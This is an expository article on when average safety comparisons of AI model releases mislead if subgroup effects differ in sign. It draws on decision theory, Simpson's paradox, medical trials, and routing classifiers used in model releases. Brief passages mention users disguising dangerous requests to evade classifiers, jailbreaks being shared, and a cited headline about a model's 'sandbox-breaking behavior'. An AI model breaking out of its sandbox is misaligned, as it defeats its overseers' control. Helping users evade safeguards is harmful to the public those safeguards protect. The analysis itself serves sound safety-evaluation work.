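# Reliability of aggregate safety comparisons when subgroup effects differ in sign

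## Average risk and subgroup risk

An aggregate safety comparison compares the average risk of a new option with that of the old one. Regulators use such comparisons when they approve drugs and vaccines, as do AI developers when they replace one model with another. The average risk can fall even when the risk rises for some people or uses. Statisticians, economists and decision theorists have studied what to do in that case, mostly for medical treatments and public policies, and much of their work also applies to AI models.

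Take a developer with a chatbot in wide use. It has trained a new model and must either put it in the old one's place or keep the old one. For this developer, risk is the probability that a request gets a harmful answer. A subgroup is one part of a division of the uses or people that the decision affects. The division has to be complete, so that every request falls in some subgroup, and the subgroups must not overlap, so that no request falls in two. The mix is the share of all requests in each subgroup. A subgroup effect is the risk under the new model minus the risk under the old one, within one subgroup, so a negative effect means that the new model is safer there. The average effect weights the subgroup effects by the mix:

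average effect = sum over all subgroups of (share × subgroup effect)

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the general version in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. They define a conditional average treatment effect for people with given characteristics, where "treatment" means any option under test, medical or not, and show that the overall average treatment effect is the mean of the conditional ones. The formula holds because both models' risks are weighted by the same mix of subgroups, so one can be subtracted from the other subgroup by subgroup. If the mixes differ, the difference between the models' average risks can be badly misleading. In the worst case, it produces a Simpson's reversal, in which one model has the lower risk in every subgroup but the higher risk in the pooled figures.

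An effect in this sense compares two answers to the same request, but in ordinary use only one of them exists. A developer has an advantage over a doctor because it can send the same prompt to both models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put each of 900 test questions on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times per model. Records of live use are harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, compares the safety of successive model versions but cannot fully separate differences between models from changes over time, because the newer models served the later conversations.

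### A fictitious release

Suppose the developer's requests fall into two subgroups, with these numbers of harmful answers per 10,000 requests. The figures are fictitious.

| | Share of requests | Old model | New model | Effect | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | 80% | 50 | 30 | −20 | −16 |
| Subgroup 2 | 20% | 60 | 90 | +30 | +6 |
| All requests | 100% | 52 | 42 | −10 | −10 |

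The old model's average is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52, and the new model's is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42. The average effect is therefore −10, although the effect is −20 in subgroup 1 and +30 in subgroup 2. Over a million requests, the new model gives 1,600 fewer harmful answers in subgroup 1 and 600 more in subgroup 2, for a net fall of 1,000.

Subgroup effects differ in sign when the new option lowers the risk in at least one subgroup and raises it in at least one other. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) uses two subgroups with opposite effects as the simplest case in which a different mix of recipients could overturn a finding about a policy's average effect.

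Subgroup 2 was already riskier under the old model, at 60 against 50. This difference in the level of risk is easy to confuse with the effect of the new model. If the new model had left subgroup 2 at 60, its users would still face more danger than anyone else, but the release would not have harmed them.

### Estimates and decisions

Producing the estimate of −10 is separate from deciding whether to release the new model, and a developer can get either one right and the other wrong.

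In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) illustrate this with two predictions of one effect, where the less accurate prediction leads to the better choice because it has the right sign. For the fictitious release, suppose that one round of testing puts the average effect at −40 and another at +2. The true average is −10, so the first estimate is off by 30 and the second by only 12. But if the developer goes only by the sign, it releases the model after the estimate of −40 and keeps the old one after the estimate of +2. Fernández-Loría and Provost score decisions by regret, the expected gap between the best available outcome and the outcome of the choice made. If the developer must either release to everyone or keep the old model for everyone, the regret is zero after the estimate of −40 and 10 harmful answers per 10,000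 requests after the estimate of +2.

Their examples come from advertising and customer retention, where a firm usually knows how large an effect has to be before an offer pays for itself. They note that this threshold need not be zero, and that moving it can reverse the result. If switching models has drawbacks that the developer judges as bad as 15 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, an average effect of −10 no longer justifies the switch. The estimate of −40 then leads to the wrong decision, and the estimate of +2 leads to the right one.

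The opposite failure, an exact estimate followed by a poor decision, probably deserves more attention in safety work. An average depends on the set of requests it covers, and the requests in a test may not resemble those in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes tests built from deliberately difficult conversations and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Using difficult conversations is sensible, since easy questions would no longer separate the models. But the average effect in such a test reflects its particular mix of requests, which may differ from the mix of user requests that the developer's decision concerns.

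A count of harmful answers also gives every harm equal weight. If each harmful answer in subgroup 2 does three times the damage of one in subgroup 1, the change in the count is still −10, but the weighted sum is −16 + 18 = +2, so the new model is slightly worse on average.

*Evaluating the Impact of Treating the Optimal Subgroup* (2016) points out that the average treatment effect compares treating everyone with treating no one, and so understates the good a treatment could do when it harms some groups. A developer may be able to make a split release, giving the new model to subgroup 1 and keeping the old one for subgroup 2, which lowers the average risk to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36. But businesses that build their products on another company's model often cannot keep the old version for long because, as Xu and Wu note, vendors retire models on published schedules.

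### Differences in size and differences in sign

Almost any new option will help some subgroups more than others. If the effects were −20 in subgroup 1 and −5 in subgroup 2, the new model would be the safer choice for both, though users in subgroup 2 might fairly complain and the developer would have good reason to ask why they gained so little. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual models that handle images, suggests a similar pattern in the Qwen family, where newer models are safer on average and the gains may be concentrated in languages with richer training data.

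Statisticians call an interaction quantitative if subgroup effects differ in magnitude but share a sign, and qualitative if the effects have opposite signs. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) takes this distinction from a 1985 paper by Gail and Simon and connects it to a long-standing claim in education that different learners benefit from different teaching styles. Qualitative interactions also occur in AI safety tests. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), a change to a small model reduced unsafe answers on average across eight languages but slightly increased them in Hebrew.

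Only a difference in sign can make the best choice differ between subgroups. Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers*, compare the best rule that can treat subgroups differently with the better of the two uniform rules, treating everyone or treating no one. The advantage of the tailored rule equals the total benefit in the subgroups that gain or the total harm in the subgroups that lose, whichever is smaller. For the fictitious release, those totals are 16 and 6 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. Releasing to everyone is the better uniform rule, and tailoring can improve on it only by avoiding the harm of 6, which lowers the number of harmful answers from 42 to 36. If no subgroup loses, the total harm is zero and tailoring adds nothing, however unequal the gains.

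This assumes that the threshold is zero. Dukes and colleagues allow for other thresholds, and mention that regulators expected Covid-19 vaccines to show at least 50% efficacy. If a switch is worthwhile only where it prevents at least 10 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, then an effect of −20 justifies switching but an effect of −5 does not, though both are improvements. The choice depends on the sign of the effect after the developer has accounted for every drawback of switching.

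Signs have another advantage over sizes, because an effect has the same sign whether it is measured as a difference or as a proportion. A rise from 60 to 90, for example, is a rise on either scale. Whether two effects differ in size, however, can depend on the scale. If a release takes subgroup 1 from 50 to 30 and subgroup 2 from 60 to 40, both fall by 20, but subgroup 1 falls by 40% and subgroup 2 by 33%.

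### Choosing the subgroups

The subgroups could be languages, kinds of harm, ways of deploying a model, or groups of people. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both through the API and on its consumer site, where a system prompt steers the model. Combining all of these would give 224 subgroups. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) separates text-only prompts from prompts that combine text with images. OpenAI reports separately on users under 18, and on tasks in which the model takes actions as well as writing answers.

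Requests are hardest to divide by user, and there is some evidence that failing to do so hides a good deal. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put common health and money questions to three leading models. Another language model graded the safety of each answer by the likelihood and severity of harm, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the automatic grader against human experts at scale, and they trust the direction of the result more than its size. The study also measured levels of risk and did not compare an old model with a new one. Even so, a developer that divides requests only by topic would group these users with everyone else who asks about debt or diet, and any harm a new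 model did to them would be averaged into the results for the whole group.

Whether subgroup effects differ in sign depends on how the requests are divided. If the fictitious requests are divided by day of the week and each day has the same 80–20 mix, every subgroup shows an effect of −10 and the new model looks safer for everybody. A further division of subgroup 1 might show that it consists of 64% of all requests with an effect of −30 and 16% with an effect of +20, which average to −20 within the subgroup. The new model would then raise the risk for 36% of requests, rather than the 20% shown by the coarser division. The average effect across all requests is −10 under each of these divisions.

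*Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) proposes fixing the number of subgroups, then finding the simple division that makes effects vary as much as possible between subgroups and as little as possible within them. This seems right for understanding a new model, but it may draw the wrong distinctions for deciding whether to release it. It could separate an effect of −60 from one of −20 while leaving a small harmed group merged with a large group that benefits. Fernández-Loría and Provost similarly criticize methods that sort people by the size of an effect when the task is to sort them by which action to take.

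Dividing the data into ever smaller subgroups does not solve the problem either, because each subgroup contains fewer observations and its effect is harder to estimate. The developer must also be able to recognise a subgroup before it can act on it. It can tell what language a request is written in, but usually not whether the sender is in debt or ill.

A developer looking at −20, +30 and −10 needs to know when the average is enough to decide on, given its available options. It also needs to know how far the mix or the effects could move before keeping the old model became the better choice. Finally, it needs to choose between deciding now and gathering more evidence while the old model continues to give 52 harmful answers in every 10,000.

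## When the average is enough to decide

With effects of −20 and +30 and an average effect of −10, the developer should release the new model if five premises hold:

1. Everyone must get the same model.
2. Harms add up, and one scale measures all of them.
3. The mix in the calculation is the mix that the model will meet in use.
4. The developer cares only about total expected harm.
5. No more evidence can reach the developer before it decides.

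The argument compares expected losses. An expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Since the developer cares only about total expected harm (premise 4), it wants the model with the smaller expected loss. If every harmful answer counts as one unit of harm and the units add up (premise 2), then over N requests

expected loss = N × sum over all subgroups of (share × risk)

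Both models would face the same known mix (premise 3), so the developer can subtract one expected loss from the other, subgroup by subgroup:

new model's expected loss − old model's expected loss = N × sum over all subgroups of (share × subgroup effect) = N × average effect

N is positive, so the new model has the smaller expected loss whenever the average effect is negative. The developer cannot combine the two models (premise 1) or wait for more tests (premise 5), so it needs only the sign of the average effect to choose between them.

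The signs of the subgroup effects matter here only through their contribution to the average. An average effect of −10 favours release equally strongly whether the effect is −10 in both subgroups or the new model raises the risk by 2 for 80% of requests and lowers it by 58 for the other 20%. Harmful answers also need not be independent, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when failures cluster.

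"How much the mix of uses can change before the decision reverses" examines the assumption that the mix will stay the same in actual use. "Whether a gain to one subgroup can offset a harm to another" discusses objections to considering only the total. "What further evidence is worth" considers the case where the developer can run more tests before choosing.

### Choosing from an estimate

In practice the developer has only an estimate of the average effect. If it can put credible probabilities on the possible effects, it can use the expected effect in the formula. Often it cannot, and for that case the economist Charles Manski recommends a different approach in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026). He builds on the statistician Abraham Wald, who judged a rule for turning data into decisions by its average results over repeated samples.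 In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed choosing the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. In common settings, picking the option with the better average result in the trial comes close to this standard. Manski calls this the empirical success rule. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) studies a decision maker who can pay for a second experiment, and arrives at the same rule when more data would be too expensive.

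Medical research usually relies on hypothesis tests instead. A conventional test keeps the old treatment unless the evidence for the new one is strong, with a 5% limit on the chance of adopting a treatment that is no better. Manski objects that nothing in the theory of testing justifies this asymmetry, and that a test does not account for how serious each mistake would be.

Suppose the developer's estimate has a standard error of 10. If the true average effect is −10, the empirical success rule wrongly keeps the old model about 16% of the time, for a regret of 1.6 harmful answers per 10,000 requests. A 5% test wrongly keeps it about 74% of the time, for a regret of 7.4. If the true effect is +10, the test has the lower regret, about 0.04 compared with 1.6 for the empirical success rule. The test is worth using only if a harmful release is much worse than an equally large missed improvement,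 and premise 4 rules that out.

Manski's example is an early Covid-19 trial in which 19 of 99 patients on the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir died within 28 days, against 25 of 100 on standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial's investigators reported no benefit. Manski thinks a doctor could reasonably have taken the result as suggestive evidence in favour of the drugs. Larger trials later in 2020 found that the drugs did not reduce deaths. The later results show how much the argument depends on premise 5, but they do not refute the empirical success rule, which can only use the evidence available at the time.

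### Splitting the release

If the developer can give different models to different subgroups, it has four options. *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (Manski, 2013) sets out the same four options for two treatments and two recognisable groups of patients.

| Subgroup 1 gets | Subgroup 2 gets | Harmful answers per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
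| Old model | Old model | 52 |
| New model | New model | 42 |
| New model | Old model | 36 |
| Old model | New model | 58 |

A full release beats the old model, but a developer that can choose a model separately for each subgroup can do better. The expected loss is a sum with one term for each subgroup, so the developer minimises it by minimising every term. The sign of each subgroup effect therefore determines which model that subgroup should get, regardless of the average effect.

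In a medical example, a trial of 13,608 heart patients compared prasugrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an older drug, clopidogrel. According to *Overcoming limitations of current antiplatelet drugs*, 9.9% of the patients on prasugrel died of cardiovascular causes or had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke, against 12.1% on clopidogrel. But in patients with an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode), the balance of clotting and bleeding suggested a net harm from prasugrel, and *Current Strategies to Guide the Antiplatelet Therapy in Acute Coronary Syndromes* advises doctors not to prescribe it to them. Doctors can easily identify these patients by asking about earlier strokes.

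A finer division can improve the best split further. If subgroup 1 contains a harmed part that makes up 16% of all requests and has an effect of +20, keeping the old model for that part as well lowers the number of harmful answers from 36 to 32.8. Manski proves that if the planner knows the effects, more information about the people concerned can never worsen the best available result.

*Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) defines an ideal rule that gives each person the treatment that is better for them, and bounds how much this rule could gain over the best single treatment. For the fictitious release, an ideal rule would send each request to a model that answers it safely, if either does. If the two models never fail on the same request, no harmful answers remain. If their failures overlap as much as possible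 within the original two subgroups, 36 harmful answers remain, and the simple split already does as well as any rule could.

All this requires the developer to know which subgroup the new model harms. If it gives each subgroup the wrong model, it ends up with 58 harmful answers, more than if it gave everyone the same model, old or new. Manski studies a planner who can tell the groups apart but has seen only average results from an experiment. A developer that knew only the mix of subgroups and the averages of 52 and 42 would be in this position. Giving the new model to subgroup 1 and the old model to subgroup 2 could then produce anything from 0 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, if all the new model's failures fell in subgroup 2 and all the old model's in subgroup 1, to 94, if it were the other way round. A full release is certain to produce 42, a better worst case than any other option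 has, so the average can remain a reasonable guide even when a split is possible.

However, estimates of the subgroup effects don't need to be perfect. *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules* (2011) shows that if a statistical model predicts outcomes with little excess error, a treatment rule based on its predictions does almost as well as the best rule.

### Obstacles to a split

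To recognise the requests in a subgroup, AI companies usually rely on a classifier, an automatic system that sorts requests. Suppose that a classifier sends a fraction t of subgroup 2 to the old model, as intended, and a fraction f of subgroup 1 by mistake. If the requests it reroutes are typical of their subgroups, then

harmful answers per 10,000 = 42 − 6t + 16f

With t at 90% and f at 5%, the result is 37.4, which keeps most of the gain. With t at 50% and f at 20%, it is 42.2, slightly worse than a full release. A split helps only if f is less than three-eighths of t. Subgroup 1 is four times as large as subgroup 2, so even a modest false-alarm rate can cancel the whole benefit.

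Some releases already work this way. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. They did so in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 could not reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in which suspicious cybersecurity requests go to the less capable GPT-5.2.

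These classifiers catch many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knowingly blocked almost all biology questions at launch because the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that in November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, and that Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. These figures combine t and f. To know what the split gained, one would also need the number of dangerous requests that got through.

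Users can also disguise their requests. In biology, research and misuse are often hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity to make dangerous work look ordinary. When users do this, the formula above is too optimistic, because the requests that the classifier misses are no longer typical. Suppose it catches 90% of subgroup 2 and wrongly reroutes 5% of subgroup 1, but all the extra harm in subgroup 2 comes from the 10% that it misses. Rerouting prevents none of that harm and the false alarms add 0.8, so the total is 42.8.

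Checking who is asking avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine. OpenAI lets users regain access to the stronger model for cybersecurity work by verifying their identity. Such checks mostly help legitimate users whom a classifier would turn away, and do little about a malicious user whose disguised request the classifier lets through.

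A split also requires the developer to control where the model runs. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run the model on their own computers and send it any request without the classifier. Even when the weights are secret, training a rival model on the original's answers can have a similar result. Anthropic also reroutes apparent attempts to do this with Fable, partly because others could release the copied abilities without safeguards.

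If these obstacles are too great, premise 1 holds after all. The developer then cannot achieve the 36 and must choose between 52 and 42.

### Harms of different severity

Counting each harmful answer in subgroup 2 three times was enough to make the new model worse on average. If each counts w times, the weighted average effect is −16 + 6w, which is zero when w is about 2.67. If w is higher, the developer should keep the old model.

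Doctors face the same calculation with warfarin, which prevents strokes from blood clots but can cause bleeding in the brain. Trials have usually treated stroke as the primary outcome and bleeding as a secondary one. Manski argues for including both in a single measure of patient welfare that weights each combination of outcomes by its probability. *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke* uses a similar measure. It multiplies the increase in the rate of brain bleeds by a weight for their greater severity, then subtracts the result from the reduction in the rate of strokes.

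The right weight is hard to determine. *The optimal antithrombotic strategy for post-stroke patients with atrial fibrillation* uses three published values for the severity of a brain bleed relative to a stroke from a clot: 1.5, 2.44 and 3.08. If the harms in the fictitious release differed by the same factors, the weighted average effect would be −7, about −1.4 and about +2.5, so the release decision would depend on the weight. In the medical study, however, newer anticoagulants alone were better than antiplatelet drugs alone, and warfarin was worse, under all three weights. A developer that gets the same sign with every plausible weight does not need to choose one.

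A single weight may also be wrong for some of the people it covers. *Reducing age bias in decision analyses of anticoagulation* points out that the relative severity of a bleed and a stroke depends on life expectancy. For a patient with a week to live, any event that means a week in hospital is about equally bad. Similarly, a chatbot's wrong answer about debt could lead to a late fee for one user and the loss of a home for another.

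Severity can differ between models as well as between subgroups. If the new model's 30 harmful answers in subgroup 1 are on average twice as severe as the old model's 50, the weighted risk there rises from 50 to 60. The new model then does more harm in both subgroups, even though its overall rate of harmful answers is lower. This may be realistic, since a more capable model could fail less often but give more effective help when it does.

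### Harms that do not add up

Severity weighting still requires assuming that the hundredth harmful answer does as much damage as the first. This is reasonable for bad advice about diet, where one person's illness does not make another's worse, but less so for cyberattacks or financial panics, where many failures at once can overwhelm whoever has to deal with them. The experiment in Manski's 2013 paper assumes that subjects do not interact, and harms of this kind violate that assumption.

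For a small example, divide the requests into batches of 10,000 and suppose that the damage from each batch is the square of its number of harmful answers. The old model gives 52 in every batch, so the damage is 52², or 2,704. The new model gives 24 in subgroup 1 in every batch. In subgroup 2 it gives none in nine batches out of ten and 180 in the tenth, perhaps because someone has found and shared a way round its safeguards. It still averages 42 harmful answers per batch, but its average damage is

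0.9 × 24² + 0.1 × 204² = 4,680

The new model has the lower rate of harmful answers but does over 70% more damage. The developer can still minimise expected loss, but it has to calculate the damage in each batch before averaging, because the average rate doesn't show how the failures cluster.

Even when harms do add up, the average rate can mislead if a single category is catastrophic. Suppose one answer in subgroup 2 could help someone cause a disaster as bad as 10 million ordinary harmful answers. If the new model raises the chance of such an answer by one in ten billion per request, the expected loss rises by the equivalent of 10 ordinary harmful answers per 10,000 requests, which cancels the benefit of the release. No feasible test could detect a change that small by counting harmful answers, so the developer would have to estimate it another way, for example from what the model can do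 and who might want to misuse it. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it accepted so many false alarms in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic.

Some people will doubt that any severity weight can express how much worse a disaster is than a bad diet tip. *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment* (Petit, Biau and Porcher, 2025) develops treatment rules for outcomes that doctors have ranked by priority. It builds on a method that compares patients in pairs, starting with the most important outcome and moving to the next only if the two patients tie. This method needs no severity weight, but it seems a poor fit for rare disasters. If a disaster occurs in one case in a million, almost every pair ties on it, and the lesser harms decide nearly all the comparisons.

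## The sure-thing principle and its conditions

In the fictitious release, the developer needs to know the subgroup mix because the new model helps one subgroup and harms the other. If a new model were safer for both, the developer could presumably choose it without knowing the mix. Leonard Savage stated this reasoning in general form in 1954 and called it the sure-thing principle.

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a story. A businessman is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win. So he decides to buy, although he does not know who will win. In general, someone who would prefer option f to option g on learning that an event B had happened, and also on learning that it had not, should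 prefer f to g while knowing nothing about B. As the computer scientist Judea Pearl recounts in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), Savage knew of no other "extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

Despite this, Savage never made the principle an axiom of his theory. Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, quotes his reason, which was that such an axiom would have to refer to knowledge and possibility, and the theory defined neither. Samet uses a formal model of knowledge that economists developed later to restate the principle as advice to follow the better informed. Suppose Adam and Eve want the same thing. If Adam knows what Eve has decided and that she knows everything he does, he should make the same decision. A developer that cannot tell which subgroup a request belongs to could reason this way about a colleague who can. If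 the colleague would send every request to the new model, the developer should do the same.

### Safer in every subgroup

A new model dominates the old one across subgroups if it is at least as safe in every subgroup and safer in at least one. If both models receive the same mix of requests, a dominant new model is also safer on average, as long as some requests fall in a subgroup where it is safer. This is because the difference between the models' average risks (new minus old) is then the average effect, the sum of share × subgroup effect. No subgroup effect is positive, and at least one with a nonzero share is negative, so the sum is negative.

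In Savage's story, the two election results correspond to the subgroups and their probabilities to the shares.

For an example, take a second fictitious release, with an easy subgroup and a hard one. The new model lowers the number of harmful answers per 10,000 requests from 50 to 40 in the easy subgroup and from 200 to 180 in the hard one. If h is the share of hard requests, the average effect is

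−10 × (1 − h) − 20 × h = −10 − 10h

This is −10 if all requests are easy, −20 if all are hard, and in between for any other mix. The developer can choose the new model without estimating h. Learning h would not change the choice, so the information has no value here (see "What further evidence is worth"). The developer also doesn't need to decide how much worse a harmful answer is in one subgroup than in the other, because multiplying a negative effect by a severity weight leaves it negative, as long as the two models' harmful answers within a subgroup are equally severe.

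### Simpson's reversal

Suppose the developer now looks at its records of live use. The new model went first to paying customers, who ask harder questions, and the old model served everyone else.

| | Old model's risk | New model's risk | Old model's mix | New model's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 90% | 50% |
| Hard | 200 | 180 | 10% | 50% |
| Pooled | 65 | 110 | | |

The old model's pooled figure is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 65, and the new model's is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 180 = 110. The new model is safer for both easy and hard requests, yet its overall rate of harmful answers is much higher, which is a Simpson's reversal. A developer that looked only at the pooled figures would withdraw the new model, even though it is safer for every customer.

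A reversal can occur with a smaller difference in mix than the one in this example. The new model's pooled figure is 40 + 140h, where h is the share of hard requests in its records, and it exceeds the old model's 65 once h passes about 18%. Hard requests make up 10% of the old model's records, so a difference of about eight percentage points is enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reports a real reversal from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group. The entry also gives conditions that are each enough to rule out a reversal. One is that both options have the same mix, as in the proof above. Another is that one option's highest subgroup risk is below the other's lowest. To meet this condition in the example, the new model would need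 a risk below 50 even for hard requests. No pair of mixes could then make it look worse. The entry cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That is somewhat reassuring for a researcher with arbitrary data, but probably much less so for a developer that chooses which customers get a new model first.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, trace the paradox to the use of a different aggregation rule for each option. In the table, the old model's risks have weights of 90% and 10%, while the new model's have weights of 50% each. The repair is to apply one set of weights to both:

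risk at a common mix = sum over all subgroups of (common share × risk in the subgroup)

At the old model's mix, the new model's risk is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 180 = 54, compared with 65 for the old model, so the average effect is −11. At the new model's mix, the old model's risk is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 125, compared with 110 for the new model, so the average effect is −15. The effect is negative at every common mix because the new model has lower risk in both subgroups. Its size still depends on the mix, so a developer that wants to know the size of the improvement should use the mix it expects after the release. When subgroup effects differ in sign, the choice of mix can also determine whether the average effect is positive or negative.

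An analyst can get the same result by weighting the records. To bring the new model's records to a 90/10 mix, each easy request counts 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times and each hard one 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 times. This works badly when a subgroup is much rarer in the records than in the target mix. If only 1% of the new model's requests had been hard, each would have to count about ten times to reach a share of 10%, and a handful of harmful answers could change the estimate substantially. If the new model had received no hard requests, weighting could not correct for their absence.

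Reweighting also assumes that the division captures every difference between the two sets of requests that affects the risk. If paying customers' hard requests are harder than other people's, the comparison within the hard subgroup is unfair in the same way as the pooled one. A finer division could reverse it, and the data alone don't show when to stop dividing. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) describes an imaginary study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall. Within every age group, smokers get lower grades, but when the age groups are further divided by parents' income, smokers get higher grades in every group.

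Sending the same prompts to both models avoids the problem, because the mix is then identical however the prompts are divided into subgroups, including in ways nobody has considered. Randomly assigning live requests to the two models works nearly as well, because the mixes then differ only by chance. The developer should prefer either comparison to records of who used which model.

### When the release changes the mix

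The same table could also arise if the release itself changed the mix. Suppose the developer gave the new model to everyone, and users noticed that it coped better with difficult problems and began to bring it more of them, which moved the mix from 90/10 to 50/50. The release would then have caused the rise from 65 to 110. Reweighting to the old mix would still give 54, but that is the rate the developer would have seen if users had not reacted to the new model.

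The numbers are the same in both histories, so only knowledge of what caused the change in the mix can distinguish them. Pearl illustrates this with medical data that could be divided by gender or by blood pressure. A treatment does not change a patient's gender, so if men and women took it at different rates, the results for each gender are the ones to trust. But a treatment can change blood pressure, and may help or harm patients partly by doing so. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would leave out that part of its effect, so the pooled result is the right one.

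Pearl's back-door criterion sets two conditions for a suitable division into subgroups. The option must not affect the characteristic that defines the subgroups, and the division must account for every common cause of the choice of option and the outcome. For a chatbot, the language of a user's first message would usually meet the first condition. The length of the conversation might not, because a more engaging model could lead people to talk for longer. If long conversations are more dangerous, comparing conversations of equal length would miss the harm a model causes by making conversations longer.

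In another of Pearl's examples, smallpox inoculation looks worse in every subgroup but is better overall. It carried a risk of a fatal reaction for everyone who received it, yet it reduced deaths in the whole population by eradicating the disease. Pearl's *Simpson's Paradox* (2016), a commentary on four papers, argues that nobody finds this paradoxical, because people can see that asking about the injection's direct effect is different from asking about its total effect on mortality.

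Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, reject Pearl's view that reversals surprise people because they think about causes, and acknowledge that their own non-causal explanation is a minority view. In earlier work, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues pointed out that a reversal is just as surprising with red and blue marbles in two bags, where nobody intervenes in anything. Only 12% of the students they surveyed knew that the proportions within two groups do not determine the proportions in the combined group. This explanation of the surprise may well be right, but it would not necessarily help a developer decide what to do. Their point that pooled and subgroup figures can both be right for the same data, depending on the question, is more useful for that purpose. A manager staffing a team to review the new model's harmful answers should plan for 110 per 10,000 requests under either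 history, but a manager choosing between the models needs to know which history is true.

Even a real rise in the rate may overstate the harm. Suppose the old model received 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard requests a day, and the release attracted another 8,000 hard ones. Harmful answers rise from 65 to 198 a day. The original 10,000 requests account for 54 of these, 11 fewer than before, and the new requests account for 144. If users would otherwise have sent the new requests to a rival chatbot that gives 200 harmful answers per 10,000 requests, they would have received 160 harmful answers, so the release made them safer. If they would not have asked anyone, all 144 are new harm. The rate is 110 per 10,000 in either case.

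A release can also change the labels on requests without changing the requests. Pearl uses a joke attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, in which people who move from Oklahoma to California raise the average intelligence of both states. Suppose half of the old model's easy requests have a risk of 30 and half have a risk of 70, for an average of 50. The developer keeps the old model but introduces a new classifier, which moves the riskier half into the hard subgroup. The risk among easy requests falls from 50 to 30. The risk among hard requests falls from 200 to about 94, because the added requests are less risky than the ones already in the subgroup. The overall risk is still 65, since every request gets the same answer as before. Better detection of disease has a similar effect in medicine. It moves people with mild illness from the healthy group to the sick group, and both groups appear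 to live longer. A developer that updates its model and its classifier together should therefore label all requests, old and new, with the same classifier before comparing subgroups.

### Blyth's game and Jeffrey's election

Savage's wording requires only that a person would prefer the same option with either piece of knowledge. In 1972 the mathematician Colin Blyth, who gave Simpson's paradox its name, used a guessing game based on data with a reversal to show that this is not enough. With the figures above, the game would use a file of 20,000 answers, 10,000 from each model. The player chooses a model, draws answers at random until one comes from that model, and wins a dollar if that answer is harmless.

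If the player knew that the request would be easy, the new model would be the better choice, with a 99.6% chance of winning against 99.5% for the old model. The new model would also be better if the player knew that the request would be hard, at 98.2% against 98%. By the sure-thing principle, a player who does not know which kind of request it will be should choose the new model. But the new model's overall chance of winning is 98.9%, compared with 99.35% for the old model, because the choice of model affects which kind of request the player is likely to draw. Half of the new model's requests are hard, compared with a tenth of the old model's.

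According to Pearl, Blyth recalled in December 2015, more than 40 years after the exchanges, that Savage was at first concerned about the game but later denied that it was a counterexample. Pearl does not report Savage's reasons. One possible defence is that "the request is hard" refers to a different event for each bet. One bet concerns the first answer drawn from the old model and the other the first answer drawn from the new model, and these are answers to different requests. The businessman's election is the same election whether he buys or not. Pearl insists that the game refutes the principle as Savage worded it, but not a version with an added condition about causes. The disagreement may be mostly about how much of that condition Savage had already assumed.

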